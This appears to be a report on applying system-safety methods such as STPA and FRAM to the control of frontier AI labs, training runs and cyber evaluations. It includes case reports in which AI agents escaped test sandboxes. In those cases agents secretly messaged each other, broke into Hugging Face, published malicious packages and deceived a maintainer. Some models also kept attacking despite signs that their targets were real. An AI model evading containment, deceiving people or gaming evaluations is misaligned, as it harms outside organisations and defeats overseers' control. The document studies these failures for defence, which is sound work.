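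The planner also receives a list of triggers for repeating the analysis. Some are planned events: a new model, a new contractor, a different network setting or a change to the reward. Others come from assumptions that may stop being true. For each assumption, Leveson and Thomas recommend recording how and when somebody will check it, and what to do if it fails. Deciding on the response in advance matters because people under pressure tend to explain away bad news. In the weekend test, the most important assumption to check is that the model needs at least 30 minutes to do harm. Any test in which a model does harm in less time would trigger a repeat of the analysis.

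A hazard that occurs should also trigger a review, even if it causes no loss. If a lucky firewall setting blocks the model's traffic on Saturday, nobody is harmed, but under the analysis this traffic could not occur. Leveson describes a chemical company that classified a catalyst as inert in the 1970s. The catalyst's composition and manufacture changed over the years, and two explosions at the company's plants involved it. The company's engineers still assumed it was inert when they designed a new plant, which later had a serious accident with the same catalyst.

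Repeating the whole analysis for each test would take a lot of time. An eight-member team that was new to STPA took about 300 hours over three weeks to analyse the automated vehicles and robots in the aircraft factory. The weekend test itself lasts 62 hours. A developer that runs such tests regularly would do better to analyse once what the tests have in common, and then examine only what has changed. If next month's test uses the same network and staff but a faster model, the analyst can start with the time to harm and check which requirements still meet it.

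## Analyses of AI developers made from public documents

The planner of the weekend test could ask the contractor what its firewall let through, but an analyst outside a frontier developer seldom has anyone to ask and must work from published material, such as the company's safety framework, system cards and posts about monitoring. Mylius and, separately, Carlucci and colleagues have analysed a frontier developer from outside. Both studies cover operations in which a company lets an AI coding agent work on the company's software and research. Neither covers a training run or a dangerous-capability evaluation, although several of their findings apply there too.

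Mylius's study demonstrates the method on a small part of the problem. He took his scenario from a safety case that Tomek Korbak and colleagues had sketched in 2025, in which an AI agent runs experiments on confidential code and nobody knows how far to trust it. He analysed only the period after the company has put the agent to work, leaving out the earlier design and testing of the safeguards. He listed six losses but pursued only the loss of intellectual property. He followed one hazard from a threat model with 18, and explored the causes of only four unsafe control actions. He picked those four to show a range of causes and doesn't claim that they matter most.

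Carlucci and colleagues modelled a generic lab, based mainly on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and on Californian and European law. They defined loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop an AI system's changes to code, infrastructure, evaluations or deployment in time to prevent serious harm. This is a much lower threshold than the extreme case in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, where nobody has a clear way to regain control. They assumed that the lab already monitors its agents, reviews their code and restricts what they can reach, and asked what could still go wrong.

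They also considered estimating probabilities, as researchers have done for AI-assisted cyberattacks, but decided against it. There is no accepted method for breaking a loss of control into steps, there are no catastrophic cases to count, and tests of a model's inclination to misbehave are still immature.

### Who has the authority to act

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is a method for checking a system that exists only as a plan. Cody Fleming developed it in a 2015 thesis at MIT. The analyst starts from a concept of operations, a document that sets out who will control what, and with which commands and feedback. The analyst then checks whether each control loop is complete, whether somebody holds each safety responsibility, and whether controllers that share a process coordinate.

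AI developers publish no such document, so Carlucci and colleagues compiled one from safety frameworks, system cards, risk reports and legislation. They recorded every control relationship as a row with a controller, a command, a controlled process and a feedback channel. They entered "absent" when the sources did not address a governance question, unless the practice was so common in the industry that its omission would not suggest a company lacks it.

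In a second pass, they compared the requirements that followed from this structure with outside research, press investigations and whistleblowers' accounts, and marked each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown. Each "unknown" becomes a specific question that the company would have to answer before an outsider could judge the structure.

The first pass produced 21 rows and about 50 points where the structure looked incomplete or inconsistent. The published material is fairly detailed about the safeguards that check individual actions, and most of the questions about those safeguards concern capacity, such as whether human reviewers can keep up with the volume of code. The material is much less detailed about who sets the rules and who can change course. The table gives six of the rows.

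| Control action | Named controller | Stated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain the policy on what the model may access | None | None |
| Assess catastrophic risk from internal use and summarise it every quarter | None | None |
| Pause, restrict or reroute the model's use if confidence in it drops | None | None |
| Report safety incidents to the regulator | None | The incident itself |
| Authorise temporary internal use before a full audit | Executive safety officer | None |
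| Authorise or restrict capability levels, training intensity and scope of deployment | Executive safety officer | None |

Some of the four unowned commands are more concerning than others. California requires developers to report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, and to summarise catastrophic risk from internal use. A company subject to these rules probably has someone who carries them out, so the gap is more likely to be in what it publishes than in what it does. Carlucci and colleagues allow for this possibility in all four cases.

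It is harder to assume that anyone has the authority to pause a model. Carlucci and colleagues emphasize that the documents name an officer who can widen a model's use before an audit, but nobody who can narrow it. Their own table weakens this point, because it shows that the same officer can also restrict the scope of deployment when making decisions about scaling. The documents still don't name anyone who can pause a model that is already running when something looks wrong. During a training run or a cyber evaluation, that power matters more than the power to restrict the next stage, because the model may do damage within the hour.

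Two months after the study, OpenAI described its 30-minute rule for suspected breaches. The rule makes the safety, security and research teams responsible for the pause, which is part of an answer, but an analyst would still want to know which team decides when they disagree.

The missing owner of the access policy is part of a wider pattern. Carlucci and colleagues found four safeguards that enforce rules on the agent, but no stated controller who writes and updates those rules. Reviewers examine each code change separately, so an agent's access could grow through many reasonable exceptions without anyone assessing the total. In the weekend test, someone likewise has to own both the list of permitted network routes and the firewall that enforces it.

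Two less prominent entries concern gaps in how information is passed on. Employees can report worrying behaviour by a model, but the documents don't describe how they would learn what happened to the report. The lab also runs a monitor over records of past sessions, but the documents don't identify who receives its findings. If nobody does, the monitor could detect a problem without anyone learning of it.

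### Stop commands that come too late

The most useful scenario in Mylius's study is about a delayed shutdown. The safeguards team detects an AI agent trying to send confidential data out of the company. The protocol calls for a shutdown, but the agent is partway through high-priority research that the research leaders want finished. The team convinces itself that closer monitoring will contain the risk. Security staff who disagree lack the authority to enforce the protocol, and those who have it underestimate the harm from a leak relative to the harm from a delay. The agent keeps running, the data leaves the company, and everyone involved learns that a deadline can override the protocol.

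In this scenario the monitoring works and the feedback reaches the right people. The timing condition from the weekend test shows why a better monitor would not help. Detection takes almost no time, but the decision to stop takes as long as the argument about it. The delay has two causes that a planner can address separately. People falsely believe that extra monitoring can substitute for stopping, and stopping requires the consent of those whose work it interrupts. A planner could let someone who is not responsible for the research deadline decide when to stop, and could require permission only for a restart.

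Carlucci and colleagues also found that a stop command can come too late, although they started from a different hazard, that the safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or degree of autonomy. Their STPA has three controllers: an oversight team, a software engineer and the agent. One of the seven commands they examined is the oversight team's command to stop a running copy of the agent, which is unsafe if it comes after the agent has produced something harmful. Typical causes of the delay are a slow decision procedure that the team must follow after recognising the need to stop, and a warning that sits in a queue before it reaches anybody.

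Their longer list of causes includes several that fit the report's earlier examples of human error. Each controller may assume that another is dealing with the problem. Repeated alarms that prove harmless may gradually raise the threshold at which people react. Relevant information may exist but not appear on the screen that staff normally watch. Another cause is that automated systems outside the control room may already have acted on the agent's output, in which case stopping the agent no longer stops the harm. The planner of a cyber evaluation therefore has to confirm that the model has stopped and also trace anything it has left running elsewhere.

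*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* adds reasons why an organisation might not want to stop at all. Its revenue or essential services may depend on the system. Leaders may have staked their reputations on the project, which makes them slow to admit a fault. People may also relax a safeguard after a period without accidents, even if they have merely been lucky.

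Similar pressures exist in a training run, where a pause leaves expensive chips idle and may postpone a release. An evaluation costs less to interrupt, but if the developer is waiting for the result before launching a product, the evaluators will face the same deadline. These are reasoned expectations, as none of the studies observed a developer delaying a shutdown for such reasons, and the studies can't show how often this happens.

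### How ordinary work can weaken sound controls

A control structure can deteriorate even when every command has an owner. Analysts use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book, to look for harm that arises while everyone is doing an acceptable job. They divide the work into functions, activities such as "review the code", and describe each by up to six aspects: what starts it, what it produces, what must already be true, what it uses up, what regulates it, and what time limits apply.

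Two functions are coupled if the output of one feeds any aspect of the other except its output, and variation in one can then affect the other. For instance, a hurried task description gives the agent less guidance, and the reviewer then receives less suitable code. The analyst looks for combinations in which several functions are at the lax end of their normal range at once.

Carlucci and colleagues modelled six functions. Four are everyday activities: a developer sets tasks for the agent, the agent writes code, reviewers and automated checks decide whether to accept it, and a monitoring team looks for suspicious behaviour. The other two, providing the computing infrastructure and setting policies, are background functions. The policies shape all four everyday activities. Monitoring happens after the agent finishes a session, so a warning may come when the code is already in use. The researchers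 derived four patterns from these connections.

**Correlated drift** begins with small adjustments that each make sense. Staff grant exceptions to permissions and remove alarm rules that have never caught anything, and the volume of code grows while the number of reviewers stays the same. Productivity, alarm fatigue and growing trust in the agent push all these adjustments in the same direction. For illustration, suppose three independent checks each miss 10% of problems, so that 0.1% of problems get past all three. If each check drifts until it misses 30%, the combined figure rises to 2.7%, which is 27 times higher, although each team sees only a threefold increase in what its own check misses.

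**Sudden model change** occurs when a lab gives staff a new model while its monitors, alarm thresholds and review habits still date from the old one. The safety margin shrinks even though nobody has weakened a safeguard. Carlucci and colleagues think this could happen if a company makes a model available internally before it has finished testing the model or built suitable monitors.

Saturation of the codebase takes months. The agent writes code, tests and documentation, reviewers accept them, and the agent then uses the enlarged codebase as context for its next task. Reviewers and automated checks also use that codebase to decide what looks normal, so any consistent bias in the agent can become part of the standard they apply to its later work.

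**Anchored review** can occur in a single afternoon. The agent submits its code with an explanation, and the reviewer reads the explanation first. The reviewer then tends to check whether the code does what the explanation describes, and is less likely to ask what else it does. More time would not necessarily help, since even a careful reviewer can be anchored. A simple countermeasure would be to have the reviewer examine the code before seeing the explanation, but Carlucci and colleagues did not test any countermeasures.

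These patterns are hypotheses about practice, because FRAM depends on observing how people actually work and the researchers had only published descriptions of how the work is supposed to go. They cite one piece of direct support, a 2025 Anthropic report that developers often approve some code changes and simple commands automatically. They dropped two other patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

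The analysis also required changing FRAM, which normally treats technology as steady and people as variable. An AI agent's output varies as much as a person's but is produced at machine speed.

Drift would show up in a company's records. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the number and age of exceptions, how long staff take to act on an alarm, and how much agent-written code each reviewer handles. A planner could collect the same figures for a series of training runs. If the number of open exceptions rises from one run to the next while the review team stays the same size, drift has begun, whatever the written policy requires.

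### Causes that begin in training or testing

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* examines loss of control in general rather than at a particular company. Its framework is a single control loop in which humans control a process that contains an AI system. For each part of the loop, the researchers identified how characteristics of AI, such as speed, opacity or the ability to deceive, could make that part fail. An analyst can use the resulting table as a set of prompts in the last step of STPA, reading from effect to cause to examine a specific system. Someone designing a safeguard or regulation can read it from cause to effect.

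The researchers tried the table on an imagined system with which an intelligence agency scans conversations for bomb threats, and found many of its rows applicable. They did not compare it with another framework, and they restricted it to systems already in operation. Even so, several causes in it originate earlier, while the developer is training or testing the model. Each leaves the people in charge with a false process model:

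- The developer believes that training has rewarded one goal, but the reward measures something slightly different, and the tests cannot tell the two apart.
- The model has acquired a goal that the reward did not specify. Under test conditions its behaviour looks right, so the evaluators don't notice.
- The model recognises that it is being tested and behaves well for that reason.
- The tests underestimate the model's capabilities, either because new ones emerge later or because the model deliberately underperforms. The developer then builds safeguards for a weaker model.
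- The developer overestimates the model and relies on it for work it cannot do.

In the training run described earlier, a model that left the tests alone would get the same score whether its goal was to write correct programs or to pass the tests. The model would also have passed an evaluation that used the same kind of test, whichever goal it had. To tell the goals apart, the evaluators would need a task on which the two goals lead to different behaviour, such as one where the only honest response is to report failure.

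These causes also connect two of the losses in the weekend test, a wrong test result (L-3) and harm to outsiders (L-1). Whoever runs the next operation will use the result as their process model and choose monitors, permissions and staffing to match it. An evaluation that underestimates a model can therefore leave the next training run inadequately guarded. Carlucci and colleagues list this consequence as a hazard, which they describe as safeguards that do not match the model's actual capabilities.

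Another hazard on their list is that the system under evaluation influences the evaluation criteria, the monitoring tools or the training data. The corresponding constraint is that people must establish and maintain all three independently of the system. A developer that uses coding agents to write its test environments or scoring programs must be able to show how it meets this constraint. Checking the agent's code with another copy of the same model would be weak evidence, because both copies may overlook the same error.

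Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, give the most direct evidence about development. They applied STPA to three systems: a statistical model that warns of infection in premature babies, a reinforcement learning program for insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. None of these is a frontier developer's agent. They analysed parts of each system's development as well as its use, and drew nine control structures in total. They also had access to people who did the work, and for the image generators the lead author interviewed eight experts and ran a workshop with 15 participants.

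A common cause across the three cases was missing feedback between teams responsible for different parts of development. Model developers often used a dataset that another group had collected and processed earlier, and they had no way to contact that group, so they could not ask whether an odd pattern in the data was an error or a deliberate choice. Rismani and colleagues also described developers who received the wrong safety requirements or had too little time to meet safety requirements before launch.

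Frontier training involves similar divisions of labour. For example, one group may prepare the tasks, another set the rewards and a third watch the run. The finding is a good reason for a planner to look for missing channels between these groups, but it can't show that any particular frontier developer lacks them.

### Applying the findings to training runs and evaluations

Most findings about internal use need some adapting before they apply to a training run or an evaluation. The table gives the closest equivalents, which are based on how training runs and evaluations work rather than on direct study of them.

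| Finding about internal use | In a training run | In a dangerous-capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| No named person can pause the model. | The researcher who wants the run to continue may end up making the decision. | The developer and the contractor may each expect the other to decide. |
| The stop comes too late. | Saved weights can undo some of the learning, but not actions on outside systems. | The model may already be attacking, because the evaluators told it to. |
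| Controls drift together. | Exceptions can pass from one run to the next with the copied settings. | A set-up that has worked many times receives less checking. |
| The model changes suddenly. | The model changes throughout the run, so a monitor can become outdated without any announcement. | Nearly every test of a new model has this problem from the start. |
| The agent's work becomes the standard. | Agents may write the training tasks or the program that scores them. | Agents may write the tests or help to judge the answers. |
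| An explanation anchors the reviewer. | Staff read "score up as expected" before looking at samples. | Evaluators read the model's summary before the record of its actions. |

In internal coding, an agent's code normally has to pass a review before it enters the company's software, so people can refuse it. Cyber evaluations and reinforcement learning with tools lack this step, because the model's commands act on machines as soon as it issues them. Developers therefore have to rely on the network restrictions and the automatic stop, without reviewers as a further safeguard.

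Carlucci et al. and Mylius also treat the AI company as the whole system, which would not suit many evaluations. A contractor that hosts a test network would fall outside that system, and so would a government institute that tests the model on its own machines. An analyst who copied either control structure would therefore miss the handover between organisations.

Carlucci and colleagues' list of controlled processes barely covers training and evaluation. The nearest entry is the executive officer's authority over "training intensity", for which the documents describe no feedback. An analyst extending their work to training could start by asking what information reaches the officer during a run, who sends it, and how quickly it would arrive if the run went wrong.

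### If the model acts strategically

Engineers developed these methods mostly for machines that do not try to mislead their operators. *Engineering a safer world*, a 2026 essay that shares its title with a book by Leveson, recommends the approach but says that an AI agent differs from other controlled processes because it can "act back" on the people and systems above it. Its author worked on risk modelling at AISI in 2024 and reports that the institute used one of Leveson's generic control structures as a starting point. An agent could interfere with its monitors, mislead researchers or, in more extreme cases, influence the laws that constrain its developer, and each success could make the next easier. The essay therefore suggests that this may be a security engineering problem, in which the analyst has to assume an opponent.

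This objection is strongest against FRAM, which assumes that variation comes from people and systems doing their best in imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues concede that an agent adapting its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate this assumption, but reply that none of their four patterns requires strategic intent. The patterns are therefore relevant even if every model is cooperative, though other methods are needed to analyse hostile models.

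Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) instead assumes that a company uses a highly capable model to automate AI research, and that the model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. The map covers only pathways in which the AI system takes the decisive actions without human involvement. A company could therefore miss drift caused by well-meaning staff if it used only the map, or a deliberate attempt to exploit that drift if it used only FRAM. The two may well occur together, because an opponent could use exceptions that staff have forgotten.

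STPA can include an agent's deception and its designers' mistaken assumptions in a single loss scenario. Mylius analysed a setting in which the agent might be scheming, and treated the designers' assumption that it would cooperate as a process model that could be wrong. The method lets an analyst record deception as a possible cause of loss, but knowledge of what a particular model could do has to come from a security specialist or a test of the model.

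*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* partly defends its framework by analogy with human organisations. People deceive their managers too, and a chief executive can direct an organisation that collectively knows far more than any one person. The researchers accept that AI systems may differ in kind because they are fast and could deceive on a much larger scale. They leave open whether their framework applies to very advanced AI. They suggest that if no control structure could contain a system, trying to draw one might at least show its designers that they should not build it.

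This reply works only if the analyst can see from the diagram that control would fail. An analyst who underestimates the model may draw a structure that looks sound and trust it. In a cyber evaluation, at least, the analyst does not have to decide whether the model has hidden goals, because its instructions already make it an adversary.

### How much depends on the analyst

Analysts' choices affect which unsafe control actions they identify. The tables by Mylius and by Carlucci and colleagues both include a command that stops the agent. Mylius records that a shutdown could last too long, but Carlucci and colleagues list no duration problems for any of their seven commands. This is partly because they define the command differently. Mylius's command shuts down a whole deployment, which stays down for some time, while Carlucci and colleagues' command ends one running copy in a moment.

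Permissions are a more telling case, because a permission that outlasts its task is a problem of duration. Carlucci and colleagues again left the cell for duration empty, but they recorded the danger under a different heading, as a failure to change permissions that exceed what the task requires. The four questions overlap enough that an analyst who misses a hazard under one can find it under another. They help less when the analyst leaves out a type of loss from the start. Mylius traced only the loss of intellectual property, so his detailed results don't cover the loss of human control over infrastructure, which Carlucci and colleagues made a main subject.

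Mylius responds to the criticism that STPA is subjective by comparing it with numerical estimates. He argues that qualitative expert judgement may be the most appropriate approach where data are sparse and the possible harm is severe. This is a fair defence against a demand for probabilities that nobody can calculate, but it does not address disagreement between experts. To measure that disagreement, several teams would have to analyse the same lab independently and compare their lists, which none of these studies attempted.

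Using language models in the analysis adds another source of variation. Carlucci and colleagues used one to generate about 250 loss scenarios, which they then verified. Many were too specific for such a simple control structure, so they used a separate copy of the model to group them into general types. The published table contains 35 of these types. They also used a model to help read the source documents and suggest connections and patterns for FRAM. They checked its output by hand but warn that its suggestions may have skewed what they considered, and they call the results candidates, not a complete list.

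Mylius sees more promise in such help. STPA divides the analysis into small tasks with recorded links between them, so a person can check a model's contribution more easily than in an open-ended discussion. He also cites Graydon and Lehman (2025), who recommend treating safety arguments produced by language models as experimental until research has validated them. Models have become much more capable since then, but a reviewer who can reject a poor scenario may still never think of one that the model failed to propose. A sensible precaution is to have people write their own list before they see the model's, especially if the model belongs to the same family as the one under analysis.

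### What public documents can establish

An outside analysis is strongest when it identifies a gap in the stated structure. For example, if a company's documents provide for a pause but don't name anyone who can order it, any reader can verify the omission. The company can then name the person or explain why the structure works without one. Carlucci and colleagues found enough in the public record to build a plausible control structure and identify hazards, though they had feared it would contain too little for their methods.

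The same public documents cannot show whether the gap exists in practice, because a company may have assigned the responsibility in an internal document. It is equally possible that a gap exists even though the documents name an owner, because that person may be absent, overloaded or unable to act. Carlucci and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch the behaviour of misaligned models. That control loop has a controller and a range of responses on paper, but its effectiveness is unknown.

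A structure for a generic lab, compiled from several companies' documents, may also look more complete than that of any one of the companies. If one company names an owner for a task and another does not, the composite will appear to have an owner. An analyst who wants to advise a particular developer has to repeat the analysis using only that developer's documents.

These studies also do not show which gap a developer should close first. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their findings because a ranking would require records of incidents, alarms and review times that companies do not publish. They propose that developers publish summary figures and show the full data to an auditor in confidence, since details such as gaps in monitoring could help an attacker. The listed gaps should not be treated as equally serious, and a long list is not evidence that a lab is less safe than one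 whose documents nobody has analysed.

Mylius recommends a trial inside a company as the next step. One or two people would select a threat, interview those who know the system in depth, and do an STPA. They would then compare the results with the hazards found by the company's existing methods, and record how long the work took. Mylius could not make that comparison in his own study. He found causes that the sketched safety case did not address, but the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and an outsider cannot know what a company has already discussed in its internal workshops.

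## Case reports: evaluations that reached real systems

Carlucci and colleagues had to infer how a developer's staff would act when a control failed, using only published policies. Since July 2026 there have been actual cases to draw on. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have each described cyber evaluations in which models attacked real organisations, and their accounts include dates, decisions and some of the reasons for those decisions.

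CAST is the counterpart of STPA for accidents that have already happened. The investigator identifies the hazard that occurred and the constraint that should have prevented it, then draws the control structure as it was on the day of the accident. She starts with the process that did the damage and works upwards, asking what each controller was responsible for, what model of the situation it had, what feedback it lacked, and why its decision made sense at the time.

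The last question keeps an investigation from ending in blame. In the weekend test, an investigator who found that the engineer had closed a genuine alarm would also have to ask why closing it had seemed reasonable to her. The three organisations did not write their accounts to answer such questions, so an investigator has to infer some of the answers.

### OpenAI's tests and the Hugging Face break-in

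ExploitGym is a set of 898 hacking tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve hidden data. In July 2026 OpenAI ran these tasks with its misuse filters off. The main model was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an OpenAI-hosted service that fetched packages from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got out through this service and broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data.

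For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, each supposed to work alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had accidentally received an impossible task, because the flaw they were told to use could not be exploited. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

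OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice the problem. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission. | The leaders of the July response did not know the message board existed. |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board. | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. |
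| 5 July | After the service went down, responders found that somebody had taken control of it. | They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known routes. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had reported a break-in. | It contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected. |
| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual account activity led investigators to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face. | They stopped the evaluations and told Hugging Face. |

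The leaders who handled the 5 July alert thought a service had been compromised, and their response was reasonable for that problem. They did not know that agents had been using the service to communicate, so the rebuild erased the messages only as a side effect. The research model had trained during the weeks when the message board and a route to the internet were available. Repairing the service did not change what the model had learned, and by 8 July its agents had set up a new board.

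Two groups of staff had already seen such messages, one in May and one in June. OpenAI describes weaknesses in how it responded to early warning signs and escalated them. This also fits the definition of a faulty handover, because the July responders took on the problem without knowing what colleagues already knew. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which suggests neither was clear enough at the time.

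The advice of 27 June is harder to assess because OpenAI's timeline doesn't include the reasons for it. One likely reason is that the run was a hacking test, in which scanning a network can look like part of the agent's job. The staff may also have seen no sign of harm outside the research network. If so, they were in much the same position as the engineer in the weekend test, who had learned from experience to expect harmless alarms.

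The most helpful feedback would have come from OpenAI's automated monitors, which read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. They covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, quotes an unnamed employee as saying that models under evaluation run on a separate system without monitoring by default. That explains the lack of monitoring more convincingly than the purpose of the test does. OpenAI had to switch off its filters because they would have blocked the attacks it wanted to measure, but a monitor that only reads and reports would not have lowered the score.

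OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would easily satisfy the timing condition, even after allowing 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. But OpenAI improved its monitors after the incident, using what it had learned from the investigation, so the monitors in place in early July might have caught less. An earlier page would have helped only if its recipient had stopped the run, and the run continued after an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in.

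OpenAI had tested the sandbox and still described the environment as "highly isolated" in its first disclosure. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that the environment was never truly sealed, because the agents could connect to the package service. No checklist could have included the flaws the agents used in that service, because nobody knew about them. But the connection was part of the design, so an analyst drawing the control structure would have had to show it, and could then have asked who was watching it.

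The agents were also acting on a false belief. METR found that they had worked out the flags early on but thought the scoring program would check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how flags were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A fourth came to light in August. All four took place in exercises built by the contractor Irregular. The prompt stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration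 had left the connection open.

In all four cases, the models attacked real organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The fourth case, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

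Responsibility for containment was split between Irregular, which built the environment, and Anthropic, which supplied the model and the prompt. Each believed that the network was closed. Anthropic attributes the error to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". It names several checks that could have exposed the error, including testing every route to the internet before the start and watching the logs during the run. Either organisation could also have reviewed the records more thoroughly afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the event. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

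Anthropic's priorities that spring help explain why nobody checked whether the test network was closed. In April, its security team had begun a company-wide effort to protect model weights and contain internal agents, and about 150 product engineers moved to security and related work. Anthropic acknowledges that this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The test network also seemed to pose little risk because the companies in it were invented, but that reasoning held only while the network was closed.

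The misunderstanding affected the model as well as the staff. The prompt described the model's surroundings falsely, so a real company could look like part of the exercise. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still applies if somebody has left a connection open.

#### How much the false report explains

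In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had written that they thought the targets were simulated. It later withdrew that judgement. In its fuller assessment, Anthropic says it should not have relied on what the models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed.

The new evidence came partly from resampling, in which researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the record, changed the evidence it saw, and observed whether its actions changed. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw each piece of evidence on its own were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted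 the evidence in ways that let it continue.

The other two models responded differently. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model had stopped by itself in the original run, but it usually carried on when restarted. A clear statement of which systems were in scope might therefore have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, but it would be a weak safeguard for Mythos 5. Anthropic still believes that a closed network would have prevented all of the incidents.

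#### Why the first search missed a case

The July search covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Anthropic believed the model could have reached the internet. The company relied on AI agents for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The agents missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Staff noticed these in August while preparing material for METR, and found the fourth incident among them. The search also appears to have been limited to tests Anthropic believed were connected, so it would have missed any connected tests that the company wrongly believed were offline.

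Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including non-cyber evaluations and training environments. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

This is much stronger evidence than the first search, because it did not depend on anyone knowing which tests were connected. Finding the known cases again is also a useful but modest check, because the researchers already knew what those cases looked like. The second stage still depended on Claude's judgement of other Claude models. That calls for caution, because when Anthropic tried its new monitors of written reasoning on the incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case. The model's reasoning had led them to treat the environment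 as simulated.

### AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5

AISI deliberately allowed internet access when it ran one hacking challenge 122 times, with seven models and two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

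The belief that failed was AISI's judgement, made with earlier models, that the risk of open internet access was acceptable. AISI says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had also not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because until then it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. Both omissions fit the pattern that Carlucci and colleagues called sudden model change. AISI could have restricted internet access more tightly, since it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

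The prompt was also misconfigured in a number of runs, which led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break the rules, which is consistent with what METR found at OpenAI. But some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so correcting the prompt would not have prevented all the violations.

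The unsanctioned actions started on 25 July, but AISI didn't learn of the problem until 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. AISI then ended every run within an hour, so almost all of the delay was in detection. Detection also depended partly on luck, because the institute had permitted ordinary web traffic, and an agent that used only such traffic might not have triggered the alert.

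On 24 July, Anthropic identified the incident in which Mythos 5 had published malicious software during an internet-connected test. The next day, the same model began acting against real people during AISI's test, which was also connected to the internet. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. AISI's *Incident Report* does not mention an earlier warning. One day is very little time to alert every outside tester, and a warning may have gone unreported. If there was none, the people running AISI's test did not know that the model had already published malicious software during another test. However, OpenAI's public disclosure of 21 July had already given them a reason to reconsider open internet access.

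### Sorting the causes

The table sorts the main causes into the report's three weak places. The last column shows whether the organisation described the cause in similar terms or the label is an inference.

| Case | Cause | Type | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No monitor read the agents' reasoning during the evaluations. | Unmonitored point | OpenAI names gaps in safeguard coverage as a factor. |
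| OpenAI | On-call staff advised that the run of 27 June need not stop. | Misjudgement | Inferred. OpenAI does not call this advice a mistake. |
| OpenAI | The July responders did not know what colleagues had seen in May and June. | Handover | Inferred. OpenAI describes weak escalation. |
| Anthropic | Nobody was checking live whether the test network was closed. | Unmonitored point | Anthropic lists live monitoring among the missing safeguards. |
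| Anthropic | Staff relied on the network configuration alone to contain the model. | Misjudgement | Anthropic admits to relying largely on one layer of defence. |
| Anthropic | Anthropic and Irregular did not establish who would verify that the network was closed. | Handover | Inferred. Anthropic describes a misunderstanding. |
| AISI | No monitor watched the evaluation as it ran. | Unmonitored point | AISI says so. |
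| AISI | The decision to allow internet access dated from weaker models. | Misjudgement | AISI says it did not revisit the judgement in time. |
| AISI | Anthropic's discovery of 24 July may not have reached the testers. | Handover | Inferred from the dates alone. |

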